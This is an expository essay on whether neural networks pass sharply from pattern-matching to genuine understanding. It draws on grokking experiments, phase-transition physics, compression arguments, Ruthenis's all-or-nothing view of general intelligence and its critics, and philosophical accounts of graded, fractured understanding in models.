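# Is there a sharp transition from statistical pattern-matching to genuine understanding in neural networks?

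## The question and the terms it needs

According to one proposal, neural networks first use approximate statistical methods, relying on whatever regularities in their data give good answers, and then make a final, sharp transition to genuine understanding.

A neural network is a computer program built from many simple arithmetic units, and the strengths of the connections between the units determine what it computes. Training sets these strengths automatically, through many small corrections on examples. If networks shift sharply from pattern-matching to understanding at some threshold, measurements on networks below that threshold are a poor guide to networks above it.

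The proposal bundles four claims, and each could be true while the others are false:

- The change is sharp. It takes up a short stretch of training, or a small increase in data or size, compared with what went before.
- What follows differs in kind from what came before: the network reaches its answers in a new way, and does not merely get more of them right.
- The change is general and final. It covers everything the network does, and no further change of the same sort remains to come.
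- An observer can detect it, from the network's answers or from its inner workings.

A network might switch abruptly from stored answers to a real method for adding numbers, and otherwise stay the same. That change would be sharp, and a change in kind, but neither general nor final. The same switch could also happen slowly. A score can jump with no change of method if the test gives credit only above a level that a steadily improving network passes. Two networks might also give the same answers to every question anyone thought to ask, even though one has a rule and the other only imitates it well. The difference would be real, but comparing their answers would not reveal it.

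The threshold view is that one last, sharp change separates approximate statistical methods from genuine understanding. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *a case for the least forgiving take on alignment*, defends a similar view, arguing that general intelligence is all-or-nothing and that a system with it works in qualitatively different ways. The graded view is that understanding comes in degrees and in separate pieces, with no single dividing change. Neel Nanda leaned this way in a later review of Nanda and Lieberum's *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (2022), suggesting that "true reasoning" is plausibly a mix of many circuits (parts of a network that carry out identifiable computations), each with its own transition. The sceptical view is that no change produced by training on data, however sharp, would amount to understanding. Part of the disagreement is about what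 "understanding" means. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), drawing on Wittgenstein, ties it to the grasp of connections.

### Training, memorization, heuristics and rules

A neural network's connection strengths, called weights, start out random. In each training step, the network takes an input and produces an output, and a formula called the loss measures how far that output is from the desired answer. The training program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A training run may last thousands or millions of steps.

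Researchers train the network on some of the examples, called the training data, and use the rest, called the test or validation data, only to check its answers on inputs it hasn't trained on. Answering these new inputs correctly is called generalization. The loss usually falls on both sets at first, as Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024) explains. At some point the test loss starts to rise while the training loss keeps falling. This is called overfitting, and engineers normally stop training there.

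A small addition table shows what can produce these numbers. Addition mod 7 means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 7, so 5 + 4 gives 2. In the table below, 35 of the 49 entries are training data, and question marks stand for the 14 test entries.

| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | ? | 4 | ? | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | ? | 4 | 5 | 6 | ? |
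| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | ? | 6 | 0 | ? |
| 3 | 3 | ? | 5 | 6 | 0 | ? | 2 |
| 4 | ? | 5 | 6 | 0 | ? | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | ? | 0 | 1 | ? | 3 | 4 |
| 6 | ? | 0 | ? | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

A network that only memorizes stores 35 separate answers and has no rule for anything else, so it has to guess at the 14 blanks and will get about two right. A heuristic is a partial regularity that gives right answers on many inputs, including new ones, but not on all. Ordinary addition is a heuristic here because it is correct in the 28 cells where the total is below 7 and wrong in the other 21. A network that used ordinary addition, and stored as exceptions the 15 training entries that addition gets wrong, would score 35 out of 35 on the training data and 8 out of 14 on the blanks. It would need the full rule, including the wrap-around, to fill every blank correctly.

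All three networks have a perfect training score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, makes the general point that a lookup table and a rule can have the same training loss. Test accuracy separates them better, but how well depends on the test cases. If the test had consisted of just the eight blanks with totals below 7, the adding heuristic would have scored 100%. With seven numbers, anyone can check the whole table. Nobody can do that for a language, so it is much harder there to tell a good heuristic from a rule than to tell memorization from a rule.

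We can also look at what a network's answers depend on. Google's PAIR research team trained a small network on 1,200 strings of thirty 1s and 0s to report whether the first three digits contained an odd number of 1s. A network that follows the rule uses only those three digits, while one that memorizes also uses the other 27, which don't affect the correct answer but help distinguish the training strings.

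### Grokking

The best-known case of a network passing from memorization to a rule comes from *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, January 2022). They trained small transformers, the type of network that also underlies large language models, to fill in tables like the one above, most of them with 97 numbers instead of seven. The network received each number as a bare symbol, without digits or order. It therefore couldn't use ordinary addition as a ready-made shortcut, and could learn about a symbol only from the equations containing it. The paper compares the task to solving a Sudoku.

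Their most dramatic example was division mod 97. The table has 9,312 entries, and the network trained on half of them, getting nearly all of that half right in under 1,000 steps. At 100,000 steps it still showed very little sign of generalizing, and its loss on the other half had been rising since about step 100. Then its accuracy on the unseen half began to climb from chance level, and it was near perfect by close to 1,000,000 steps. The team called this grokking, after the science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein's word for understanding something so thoroughly that you become part of it. According to Quanta Magazine, they discovered it by accident when a team member went on vacation and forgot to stop a training run.

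Grokking is generalization that occurs long after a network has fitted its training data. Zhao defines the grokking delay as the ratio t_test / t_train, where t_train and t_test are the first steps at which training and test accuracy, respectively, reach a chosen level, say 99%. In the division run, the delay was on the order of 1,000.

This definition specifies a delay but not how steep the late rise is. Most plots of grokking use a logarithmic time axis, on which the interval from 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps is as wide as the interval from 100 to 1,000. A rise that looks sudden on such a plot may have taken far longer than the original memorization.

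The effect also depends heavily on conditions. For the division run, Power and colleagues switched off weight decay, a penalty on large weights, to show how late generalization can begin. In another set of experiments, weight decay more than halved the amount of training data needed, compared with most of the other adjustments they tried. With plenty of data, the training and test curves rose more or less together, but with less data the delay grew quickly. On a table of rearrangements of five objects, with 25–30% of the entries in training, removing another 1% of the data increased the median time to generalize by 40–50%. Networks trained on x³ + xy² + y mod 97 never generalized within the allotted steps, even with 95% of the table available. Networks that did learn modular addition tended to arrange the numbers in a circle, an early hint of the algorithm they had learned.

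*Omnigrok* (2022) also reported grokking on handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, though the effect was weaker and the training set-up was slightly unusual.

Accuracy can rise suddenly without prior memorization. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) withheld the answers for certain input patterns, so the networks could not memorize them and could only infer them from their effects on later, visible outputs. In one task, the output depended on whether the number of 1s in the input was odd. Accuracy on the hidden patterns stayed near zero until accuracy on the visible ones passed about 85%, then rose rapidly. Some runs failed completely, and the rest succeeded completely.

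### Phase transitions and crossovers

Researchers often call such changes phase transitions. The term comes from physics, where it means something stricter than a sudden change.

As water heats up at ordinary pressure, its density falls slightly until 100 °C, where it drops by a factor of about 1,600 as the water turns to steam. Temperature is the control parameter, the quantity varied to cause the transition. Density is the order parameter, a measured quantity that takes clearly different values in the two phases. Mathematically, the transition is a singularity, a point where some derivative of the function describing the system's energy stops being smooth.

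Above a pressure of about 22 megapascals, some 220 times atmospheric pressure, the same heating still lowers the density from liquid-like to gas-like values, quite steeply in places, but the density never jumps. This is a crossover, a fast change that stays smooth however large the system becomes. The substance is the same and the end states are similar, so comparing before and after does not show whether a transition or a crossover took place. Similarly, iron loses its spontaneous magnetization at about 770 °C in a true transition, but if an external magnetic field is present throughout the heating, the magnetization shrinks smoothly.

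A true singularity exists only in an infinitely large system. In a finite system the change is smoothed out, but a litre of water has some 3 × 10²⁵ molecules, so the smoothing is far too small to measure. *Becoming large, becoming infinite* (Lavis, Kühn and Frigg, 2021) argues that phase transitions in large finite systems are "incipient singularities", which approach true ones as the system grows. The practical test is to enlarge the system and see whether the change keeps narrowing or settles at a fixed width.

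Applying that test to a neural network requires deciding what counts as making the network larger, and an ordinary grokking experiment doesn't define a large-size limit. Zhao therefore asks for more than a steep curve before calling a change a phase transition. The order parameter should be tied to the network's mechanism, not just its accuracy, and experiments should test whether the change sharpens as width, data or computing power grows. Others use the term more loosely and say so. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) repeats a caution from Bahri and colleagues that "phase transition" in deep learning is a metaphor for a change of regime, because training takes place far from thermodynamic equilibrium.

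### Four axes along which a change can be sudden

In the division run, the change happened over training time. An ability can also appear suddenly with more data, with larger models, or from one generation of models to the next. A sharp change along one of these axes does not imply a sharp change along another.

In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) analysed a case where a network can fit its training data without getting unseen examples right. They took addition of the numbers 0 to 9, which makes 55 different sums, and a simple network that assigns each number a point in space, adds the two points and reads off an answer. Suppose the training data include 6 + 8 and 5 + 9, which both equal 14. A network that fits the data, and never gives the same answer for different summed points, must place its points so that E₆ + E₈ = E₅ + E₉. Every such pair of training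 sums adds another equation. Many arrangements satisfy a few equations, but with enough equations the points must form an evenly spaced line, and the network then gets every unseen sum right too.

Liu and colleagues' theory puts the change at about 40% of the possible sums, which matches the results from the networks they trained. The change is abrupt as the amount of training data increases. Over training time, however, the points in the theory move into line gradually. The slowest part of their misalignment shrinks as e^(−λt), and λ tends to be larger when there are more data. Liu and colleagues call the change at 40% a phase transition, although phase transitions are strictly defined for infinite systems and theirs has only ten numbers.

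*The Geometry of Thought* (2026) compares language models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. For legal reasoning, the dimensionality of the internal representations was 45% lower in the larger model, a change the paper likens to a physical phase transition. It found no such transition for mathematical reasoning. The nearly ninefold gap in size is too wide to show whether the change in legal reasoning was sudden or gradual. The contrast between the two subjects is more informative, because it shows that the change was not general.

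A sharp transition is hardest to identify across generations of models, because a new model usually differs from its predecessor in size, data and training method at once. New models also come out months apart, so even steady improvement inside a laboratory would reach the public as a series of steps.

The result also depends on what is measured. Zhao describes a simple model in which a network learns separate skills one at a time, starting with the most frequently used. Each skill appears abruptly, but the total loss declines smoothly. The loss is roughly the summed frequency of the skills still missing, and any one skill makes up only a small share of it.

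## The view that one last change separates approximation from understanding

In the full version of this view, a network begins by guessing and memorizing. It then spends a long period accumulating heuristics, and its scores climb as these become more numerous and more accurate. It may look very capable during this period, but it is still matching new problems to familiar ones, and it fails, often in odd places, where the match is poor. Finally, the network goes through a single sharp change, after which it works from the structure behind its data and the odd failures stop.

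*4 Scenarios and 2 Modifiers*, a forum post about where language models are heading, presents a close version of this view. It describes current models as "sleepwalking" because they respond to a blend of similar-looking problems from their training instead of the problem in front of them. For example, they miscount the r's in "strawberry", give wrong answers to altered versions of famous riddles, and have trouble subtracting 9.11 from 9.8. According to the post, new models fix particular failures, but others of the same kind keep turning up. The post suggests that things may just "click" at some scale. If models abruptly stopped making this whole class of errors, it would expect the cause to be a qualitative change inside them, with the model suddenly grokking the algorithm for general intelligence.

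The post gives this scenario a probability of about 10% and describes it as less plausible with each increase in scale. Another 80% goes mostly to futures in which language models never make the change. The post describes these figures as loose, but they show that a writer can take the proposal seriously and still consider it unlikely.

*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), an essay by Gwern, describes another way a network could change late in training. Gwern suggests training extremely large networks on small, varied datasets, with unusually large corrections at each step. Such a network would perform poorly "up until the end", without memorizing much, and would then reach true generalization. The essay proposes a new kind of training and makes no claim about existing models. Gwern rates the proposal "unlikely".

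### The argument from compression

The best reason to expect a network to switch to a rule is that a rule can be shorter than a list of answers. Nanda and Lieberum trained a small transformer on addition mod 113, using about 3,831 of the 12,769 (113²) possible pairs, or 30%. Each answer is one of 113 numbers, so it takes log₂ 113 ≈ 6.82 bits to specify, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. Listing all the training answers takes about 26,000 bits. Each further example adds 6.82 bits to the list, while the rule stays the same length.

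In a programming language, the rule is (x+y)%113, which takes nine characters, or 72 bits. This is shorter than a list of 11 answers. A network has to encode the rule in its weights, including a suitable representation for each of the 113 symbols, and this takes far more bits. Suppose, for illustration, that it takes 20,000.

| Share of all pairs used in training | Training pairs | Bits needed to list the answers | Cheaper solution |
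|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,277 | 8,700 | list |
| 20% | 2,554 | 17,400 | list |
| 30% | 3,831 | 26,100 | rule |
| 50% | 6,385 | 43,500 | rule |
| 100% | 12,769 | 87,100 | rule |

Storing the rule and memorizing the pairs take the same number of bits at 20,000 / 6.82 ≈ 2,930 pairs, or 23% of the table. More generally, if the rule takes R bits, it takes fewer bits than memorization once the number of training examples exceeds R / log₂ p.

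Ordinary training doesn't directly minimize the number of bits, so the argument also depends on something else pushing networks towards simpler solutions. Weight decay can do this. A comment under Nanda and Lieberum's post gives a toy case with 101 weights and 100 examples. The network can set 100 weights to 1, one for each example, or it can set a single weight to 1 that applies to every input, including new ones. The usual measure of the weights' size, the square root of the sum of their squares, is 10 for the memorizing solution and 1 for the general one, so weight decay favours the latter. The commenter used the example to argue that sudden changes were an artefact of a particular training algorithm and later withdrew that conclusion, but the comparison of sizes is still correct.

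Nanda made a similar point in reply to another reader, saying that training favours generalization only when it is the "more efficient" solution, which depends on the amount of data. Grokking occurs close to the balance point. With slightly more data the network generalizes immediately, and with slightly less it only memorizes.

Later work fits this picture. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, studied a transformer with about 12,000 weights and measured how often it grokked over many runs with different random starts. Grokking required the training data to cover a large enough share of the table, and the share needed depended mostly on the modulus p. In the formula above, p determines the size of each stored answer, though it probably affects the size of the rule as well. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* found that an estimate of network complexity rises and then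 falls as networks pass from memorization to generalization.

However, a preference for small weights doesn't by itself make the change sharp. In the toy network, any blend of the two solutions also fits the data. With n examples, the blend with the smallest weights gives the general solution a share of n/(n + 1). That is one half for a single example, 10/11 for ten and 100/101 for a hundred, so the network shifts gradually towards the general solution as examples are added. A sharp change requires solutions that don't blend well, for instance because half of the general solution is useless without the other half. Even then, the threshold is an amount of data, not a length of training.

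A network can also compress its data in stages, using partial regularities before it has the full rule. For example, it could store one answer for both x + y and y + x, which would nearly halve the list for the complete table. If the data contain only a random 30% of the pairs, both orders are seldom present, so the saving is only about 15%.

The main difference between the compression argument and the threshold view is that the first implies many switches from memorizing to using a rule, and the second only one. Multiplication mod 113, French verb endings and the moves of chess pieces each have their own list of cases to memorize and their own rule, and the rules differ in size. Each rule should therefore become worthwhile at a different amount of data. Nanda also expected that no single amount of data would lead to general grokking on a realistic task, because the amount needed varies heavily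 from circuit to circuit. The sudden formation of induction heads, circuits that help language models continue repeated patterns, would be one of these many switches.

A defender of a single last switch can add the premise that one general method helps with nearly every task. Suppose a network faces k tasks, and handling each with its own heuristics takes h bits per task. The general method takes G bits once, plus d bits per task, so it needs fewer bits in total once k exceeds G / (h − d). If G is a billion bits, h a million and d a hundred thousand, this happens at about 1,100 tasks, and the network should then change its approach to all of them together. But if different families of tasks call for different methods, there will be several switches again.

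### Ruthenis's argument that general intelligence is all-or-nothing

Thane Ruthenis, who works on agent foundations (the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems), has argued for something close to that premise, though on other grounds. Writing on LessWrong in 2023, Ruthenis set out the all-or-nothing view of general intelligence mentioned earlier.

Ruthenis models the claim on Turing-completeness. A Turing-complete system can carry out any computation that any computer can, given enough memory and time. A basic pocket calculator can't, and adding keys for square roots and percentages doesn't bring it any closer. Ruthenis also cites probability theory, where only one set of rules satisfies a few simple requirements for consistent reasoning. So some important capabilities are either present or absent, and there may be only one mathematically possible way to have them.

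Ruthenis thinks that human intelligence is a capability of this kind. People can model anything that mathematics can describe, and they build new concepts out of old ones. They can see a series of chess moves as a strategy, or a crowd of traders as a market with its own rules. Ruthenis thinks working memory limits only how much a person can handle at once, and that pen and paper ease this limit. Any agent in a world too large to fit in its mind would need the same ability, because it can't know in advance which concepts the next subject will require.

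In discussion with readers, Ruthenis divided the ability into constructing a model of any new environment and planning with that model. Someone who has forgotten tic-tac-toe, hears the rules again and has an hour to think can work out that the centre square is a good choice without playing a practice game. A system without general intelligence would have to learn this by trial and error, because it can plan only with the kinds of concepts it already has.

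Ruthenis puts language models in this group. They can do algebra with a nonsense variable name like "vulpnftj", but on this account only because training has already built a slot for variable names. Modules for arithmetic fit into modules for equations, and those into modules for mathematics in general, so a model can meet almost any request by filling in the right slots. However, it can't create new modules after training.

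Ruthenis doesn't predict an instant leap in performance. The general component might start with few resources, so the network would still rely mostly on heuristics, much as humans remained hunter-gatherers for thousands of years after reaching modern brain size. Ruthenis compares the process to an extreme case of grokking, in which the machinery forms gradually and unseen before capabilities rise sharply.

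This claim is about general intelligence, so it is related to the proposal about understanding but not the same. A network that adds mod 113 by a real rule has stopped approximating, at least for that task, but it has no general intelligence. Ruthenis also doubts that today's networks will ever make the change, and in *A Bear Case* (March 2025) expected no known way of improving AI to be enough for general intelligence. A comment that September on Zvi's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025) rejected the idea that language models are on some "sliding scale" to it.

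The comment applies the same contrast between list and rule to a whole mind. It compares language models to a gigantic flowchart that lists an action for every possible sequence of observations. An infinite flowchart could behave exactly like a general intelligence without being structured like one. A finite flowchart could only approximate that behaviour, and the approximation would get rapidly worse as the flowchart shrank.

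Ruthenis's historical example is Cyc, a project whose staff typed in experts' rules of thumb, hoping the system would start learning by itself once it had enough. The project spent about $200 million and 2,000 person-years and reached 30 million entries, and Ruthenis considers it doomed. Cyc is an awkward example for the threshold view, though, because its builders also expected a threshold.

### Objections and replies

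Several readers criticized the comparison with Turing-completeness. One pointed out that even extremely simple systems are Turing-complete, such as Rule 110, a row of cells that turn on and off according to a table with eight entries. General-purpose computers crossed that threshold decades ago and have since improved gradually, through more memory and better programs. Neural networks might therefore have already crossed the only sharp threshold, perhaps as early as 1995. The same reader noted that people had once expected logic, strategy games, language and art to require some general core, but that each had turned out to break down into parts like any other technology.

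Ruthenis replied that Turing-completeness is necessary but not sufficient, because the system also needs the general planning method. That method is useful only with a complicated model of the world and a large stock of heuristics, so a small network from 1995 would have learned something narrower. If the method were useful without them, Ruthenis added, programmers would have worked it out last century. This reply is consistent, but it removes much of the argument's support. Mathematicians can prove that Rule 110 is Turing-complete, but nobody has defined the planning method precisely enough to prove that a system must have all of it or none.

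Another reader saw a sharp line only between idealized minds with unlimited memory and speed, and a wide range of abilities among real ones. A further commenter offered a geometric series as a better analogy. The sum 1 + r + r² + … is 2 when r is 0.5 and 10 when r is 0.9, and it becomes infinite when r reaches 1. The sum is either finite or infinite, but it climbs steeply well before it becomes infinite. If the series stops after 100 terms, as it would in any system with limited resources, the break at 1 disappears. The sum is then about 63 at r = 0.99, 100 at r = 1 and 170 at r = 1.01. Phase transitions are likewise sharp only in infinite systems.

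One critic accepted that universality is binary but still expected no jump, because heuristics would become steadily more complex and general until they were general enough. Ruthenis answered that the character of the system changes at that point, because it can now build new concepts on its earlier ones without waiting for outside feedback. The critic agreed that this creates a new feedback loop but saw no reason to think it stronger than existing ones, such as AI helping researchers build better AI. Ruthenis replied that it would be, because thinking is faster than experimenting and existing data may already contain enough evidence for many undiscovered laws. This is a reason to expect faster progress after the threshold, but it has little bearing on whether the threshold itself is sharp.

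The two sides also disagree about animals. Ruthenis argues that if there were only specialized abilities, we should sometimes see an octopus succeed by means that no human could ever understand, but people seem able to work out the reasons for any animal's behaviour. The critics offer a simpler explanation, in which language and culture allowed people to accumulate concepts over many generations, without any new binary property. Ruthenis thinks that language and culture are impossible without general intelligence. Language models look like a counterexample, since they use language fluently and Ruthenis denies that they are generally intelligent. Ruthenis replies that they don't have language in the relevant sense. This answers the counterexample, but makes it harder for evidence from language models to count against the position.

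Even a real jump to general intelligence might end at or below human level. Ruthenis believes that nearly all humans have general intelligence, which would mean that a system can have it and still have quite modest powers. Ruthenis replied that humans are held back by the brain's limited computing power and by their inability to rewrite their own instincts, and that there is no reason for an AI's abilities to stop at exactly the same place. Developers would also have trouble noticing a weak general intelligence, because from the outside it would look like a very capable system that lacked general intelligence, so they would keep enlarging it. The first such system might even start with far more computing power than it needed. But one critic remarked that if behaviour can't reveal general intelligence at or below human level, it is unclear how we know that humans have it. Ruthenis relies on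 introspection and on the claim that nothing has proved impossible for humans to model. The critic considered humanity's success at science much better evidence, in which case a similar test could work for machines.

### What the threshold view predicts

If the threshold view is right, unrelated weaknesses should disappear together. A model that miscounts letters, falls for altered riddles and can't plan with an unfamiliar concept should lose all three faults in one short stretch of training, and researchers who look inside it should find a new mechanism that the three tasks share. In Gwern's version, the network would also become immune to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause mistakes. On the graded view, the faults should disappear one by one, each when the model has enough data to learn the relevant circuit. The sceptical view doesn't imply any particular order.

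The change should also let a model master subjects that its training data don't cover. Ruthenis considered testing this by training a model on everything known up to some date and seeing whether it could make the discoveries that came next. The model might succeed over a short interval just by combining existing ideas from separate fields, while most humans would also fail over a long one, such as 1940 to 2020. A critic suggested removing one field, such as complexity theory, from the training data and giving the model the problems that led people to invent it. This avoids having to choose dates, but researchers would have to find and remove every trace of the field.

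Ruthenis's 2023 essay could still cite the absence of scientific breakthroughs by language models, but AI has since proved the Riemann hypothesis. According to *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), the prompt came from an Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician and who left the mathematical choices to the company's model, Claude. It also warns that a generic prompt can hide the human expertise that went into choosing the problem, training the model and checking the solution. Nor does the proof settle the matter for defenders of a threshold. *4 Scenarios and 2 Modifiers* had allowed that language models might automate formal mathematics without general intelligence, by drawing on a huge stock of known techniques. It gives inventing information theory or category theory as examples of a harder test.

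The claim that this change is the last one can also be tested. If so, further training should make the network faster and better informed but not change its method again. If a model passed the supposed threshold and later improved abruptly in one subject by acquiring a new mechanism, that would count against the threshold view, but we would expect it on the graded view.

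## The view that understanding comes in degrees and in pieces

On the graded view, a network can acquire understanding one part at a time. Philosophers described human understanding in a similar way before anyone applied the word to neural networks.

### Grasping connections

A person can know that a cup of coffee spilled without understanding why. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we understand the spill by connecting it to a knee jostling the table. Many accounts of understanding start from such connections. Jonathan Kvanvig describes understanding as a grasp of the explanatory and conceptual links between pieces of information. Grimm (2011) notes in *The Value of Understanding* that several scholars think the Greek word *episteme*, usually translated as "knowledge", meant something closer to seeing how the parts of the world are systematically related. Henk de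 Regt puts more weight on use. On his account, someone who understands a theory can work out roughly what will happen in a new situation without doing the exact calculation.

Understanding in this sense comes in degrees, because connections can be few or many. Someone who connects the spill to the knee understands something about it, but would understand more if they also knew why a jolt sends liquid over a rim.

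*Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) separates understanding from competence. Competence is reliable success over a range of situations, while understanding is the mental model of how a subject fits together that makes such success possible. Queloz and Beckmann suggest people care about understanding because it is a quick guide to competence. Passengers can't watch a pilot in every kind of storm, but a few questions may reveal whether the pilot understands how speed and lift are connected.

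They also argue that compression doesn't always bring understanding, although the best argument for a switch to rules depends on a link between the two. Johannes Kepler reduced two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary observations to three laws. A stenographer could also have shortened Brahe's records by abbreviating recurring words, but this would have taught nobody anything new about planets. So when a network's complexity falls during training, we still need to know whether the shorter description captures how the thing it describes works.

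### Freeborn's four conditions

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, turns this general idea into conditions that a machine could meet. The account is deliberately thin and requires neither consciousness nor language. A system understands some property of a target insofar as:

- Part of the system works as an adequate model of some aspect of the target. "Adequate" means good enough for the system's purposes, so the model may simplify or distort.
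- The model tracks the property systematically, without memorizing it.
- Bridge principles connect the model's terms to the target's. In a network that adds, these include the rule that turns each number into an input symbol and the rule that reads an answer off the output.
- The system can use the model to derive the property, at least approximately.

The last two conditions exclude cases where researchers can extract a fact from a network's activity only with their own tools. The network may contain the information in such cases, but the extraction doesn't show that the network can use it. The conditions also apply to one property at a time, so a system may understand the shape of an orbit but nothing about its cause.

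Freeborn treats memorization as the zero point of a scale and proposes two ways to measure distance from it. The first is description length, as in the compression argument. A hypothesis H compresses the data D if L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D), where L is length in bits and L(D | H) is the length of whatever H leaves unexplained. The second is robustness, meaning that the system's prediction should stay the same when we change a situation in ways that don't affect the property being predicted.

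The addition table mod 7 from the first section shows how robustness can come in degrees. One test is to swap the two numbers, which never changes the right answer. A network that has memorized the 35 training entries often fails this test, because for 11 of them the swapped sum is one of the blanks. A network that uses ordinary addition always passes, even where its answer is wrong, so stability alone is not enough. A second test is to raise the first number by 1 and lower the second by 1, wrapping around between 6 and 0. The right answer again stays the same, but ordinary addition changes its answer in 12 of the 49 cells. For example, 6 + 3 becomes 0 + 2, and its answer drops from 9 to 2. A network that uses the full rule passes both tests in every cell.

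Freeborn also holds that compression alone is not enough for understanding. An image classifier that identifies objects by their usual backgrounds has compressed its training data, but it fails when the background changes.

### From Brahe to Gauss

Freeborn illustrates the scale with planetary orbits. Brahe could say where Mars had been and estimate by interpolation where it would be next, which already required a little understanding. Kepler derived the positions from an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, but had to accept the ellipse as a basic fact. Isaac Newton showed that elliptical orbits follow from a force that weakens with the square of the distance, but had to accept this inverse-square law without explanation. Carl Friedrich Gauss could explain the law. A field that spreads evenly in all directions from a point covers a sphere with four times the area at twice the distance, so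 it is a quarter as strong there.

Kepler, Newton and Gauss each replaced an unexplained fact with a reason, though anyone looking for a single moment when pattern-matching gave way to understanding would probably choose Kepler's ellipse. None of these steps was the last, since all the models left out relativity, for example.

Freeborn also trained two neural networks on some of Brahe's observations of Mars. One fitted curves to the planet's position in the sky over time. It reproduced the observations and captured real regularities, including the loops in which Mars appears to move backwards, but it didn't model an orbit. The other had to base its predictions on an elliptical orbit around the Sun. It estimated the orbital period at 687.05 days (the modern figure is about 687) and the eccentricity, a measure of how far an ellipse departs from a circle, at 0.096 (the modern figure is 0.093).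 By Freeborn's standard, the second system understands more. However, Freeborn had built Kepler's main idea into it, so the comparison doesn't show that a network would progress from fitting curves to using an ellipse without help.

### Why understanding might stay in pieces

Scientists aim for theories that derive many phenomena from a few explicit principles. Freeborn's Fractured Understanding Hypothesis holds that deep networks often acquire real understanding but usually fall short of this ideal, in five ways:

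- Their internal variables rarely match the natural variables of the subject.
- They use a patchwork of locally effective mappings in place of a few general principles.
- A small, harmless change to the input can move it from one patch to another and produce quite different behaviour.
- They pick up regularities that hold only in the training data.
- They spread a single factor over many units and mix it with others, which makes it hard to reuse.

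Freeborn starts from the fact that large networks can fit the same data in many ways, most of them untidy. Training improves a network in small local steps, so it tends to find a patchwork of partial solutions before a general principle. Once the patchwork gives a low loss, little pushes the network towards a better solution. To find the principle, it needs extra pressure towards simplicity, such as weight decay, and a simple regularity that it can represent. Both were present when Freeborn trained a network on modular addition, and the network came to generalize.

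Queloz and Beckmann propose another reason. People have to demonstrate their understanding in conversation and pass it on to students, and both are easier with a few simple principles. A system trained only to predict accurately doesn't have to do either, so Queloz and Beckmann expect it to reach what they call opaque understanding, which predicts well but is too complicated for anyone to follow. This may be less true of language models, because much of their training text consists of people explaining things to each other.

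Freeborn's hypothesis is qualitative and gives no measure of how fractured a network is. Most of the evidence for it comes from other people's studies, because Freeborn's own four examples all show a network learning something real about a small, well-defined subject. One of those studies, by Nikankin and colleagues, found that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than by recalling the answers or following the general rule.

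### Different kinds of understanding in one model

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, an earlier paper by Beckmann and Queloz, distinguishes three kinds of understanding according to what each one connects.

Conceptual understanding involves connecting different appearances of the same thing. Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024, that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When they raised this pattern to ten times its usual maximum and asked the model what its physical form was, it answered that it was the bridge. The pattern therefore influenced what the model wrote, as well as responding to the topic.

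State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts to form facts, such as that Michael Jordan played basketball. It can also mean tracking a changing situation, as a small network does with an Othello board. Principled understanding connects many facts through a rule, and the paper's main example is a circuit for modular addition.

A model doesn't move through these levels as a whole, even though the levels seem to be separated by sharp steps. Beckmann and Queloz describe language models as a "motley mix" in which mechanisms of very different quality work in parallel. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates that the sum is about 92, while others work out that it ends in 95 and that its last digit is 5. The model combines these results to get the answer.

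The mechanisms can also conflict. Researchers found a circuit that correctly follows the logical form of simple arguments, but other mechanisms that respond to the content can override it, so the model doesn't always use the principle it has. For example, it is more likely to accept a valid argument about apples and fruit than an equally valid one that classes apples as institutions.

In another experiment, Merullo and colleagues removed components of a language model that matter only for a few particular inputs. The model became worse at reciting text word for word and at answering factual questions from memory, but its logical reasoning stayed largely intact.

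Beckmann and Queloz also contrast crystallized understanding, which a model acquires in training, with fluid understanding, the discovery of a new principle while working on a problem. They cite language models' difficulty with ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that require inferring an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. That evidence is now out of date, because OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on the second version of ARC-AGI, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026.

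### People make similar errors

Critics often take errors like the one about apples as a sign that language models only match patterns. If they are right, people should mostly avoid such errors. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 language models short everyday scenarios and asked them to choose the more likely of two words to fill a blank. In one scenario, Chicago is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the question is whether Chicago is now north or south of Ali. Another scenario replaces Chicago with a painting. Turning around doesn't change the answer in either case. The 433 questions covered 11 categories, and some asked for the outcome of an event while others asked for its cause.

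People gave the expected answer 71% of the time, GPT-5.2 87%, and DeepSeek-R1 90%. Gemma-4-12b, a much smaller model, scored 61%, but its successes and failures matched people's most closely. The last column below gives Gemma's average score for the right word minus its average score for the wrong word, so a negative number means that the wrong word scored higher on average.

| Scenario | People correct | Gemma's preference for the right word |
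|---|---|---|
| An action changes an object's state | 92% | 15.7 |
| An action moves an object | 88% | 12.0 |
| An action leaves an object's state unchanged | 79% | 2.7 |
| A distant place is in front, behind, left or right | 75% | 4.5 |
| An action leaves an object where it was | 70% | −1.0 |
| A nearby object is in front, behind, left or right | 67% | 1.3 |
| A distant place lies north, south, east or west | 64% | −2.5 |
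| A nearby object lies north, south, east or west | 58% | −7.3 |

Across all 22 combinations of category and question type, the correlation between human accuracy and Gemma's preference was 0.89. In a second group of 70 people, getting a question wrong multiplied the odds of getting it wrong again by about 3.8, so the human errors were not just lapses of attention.

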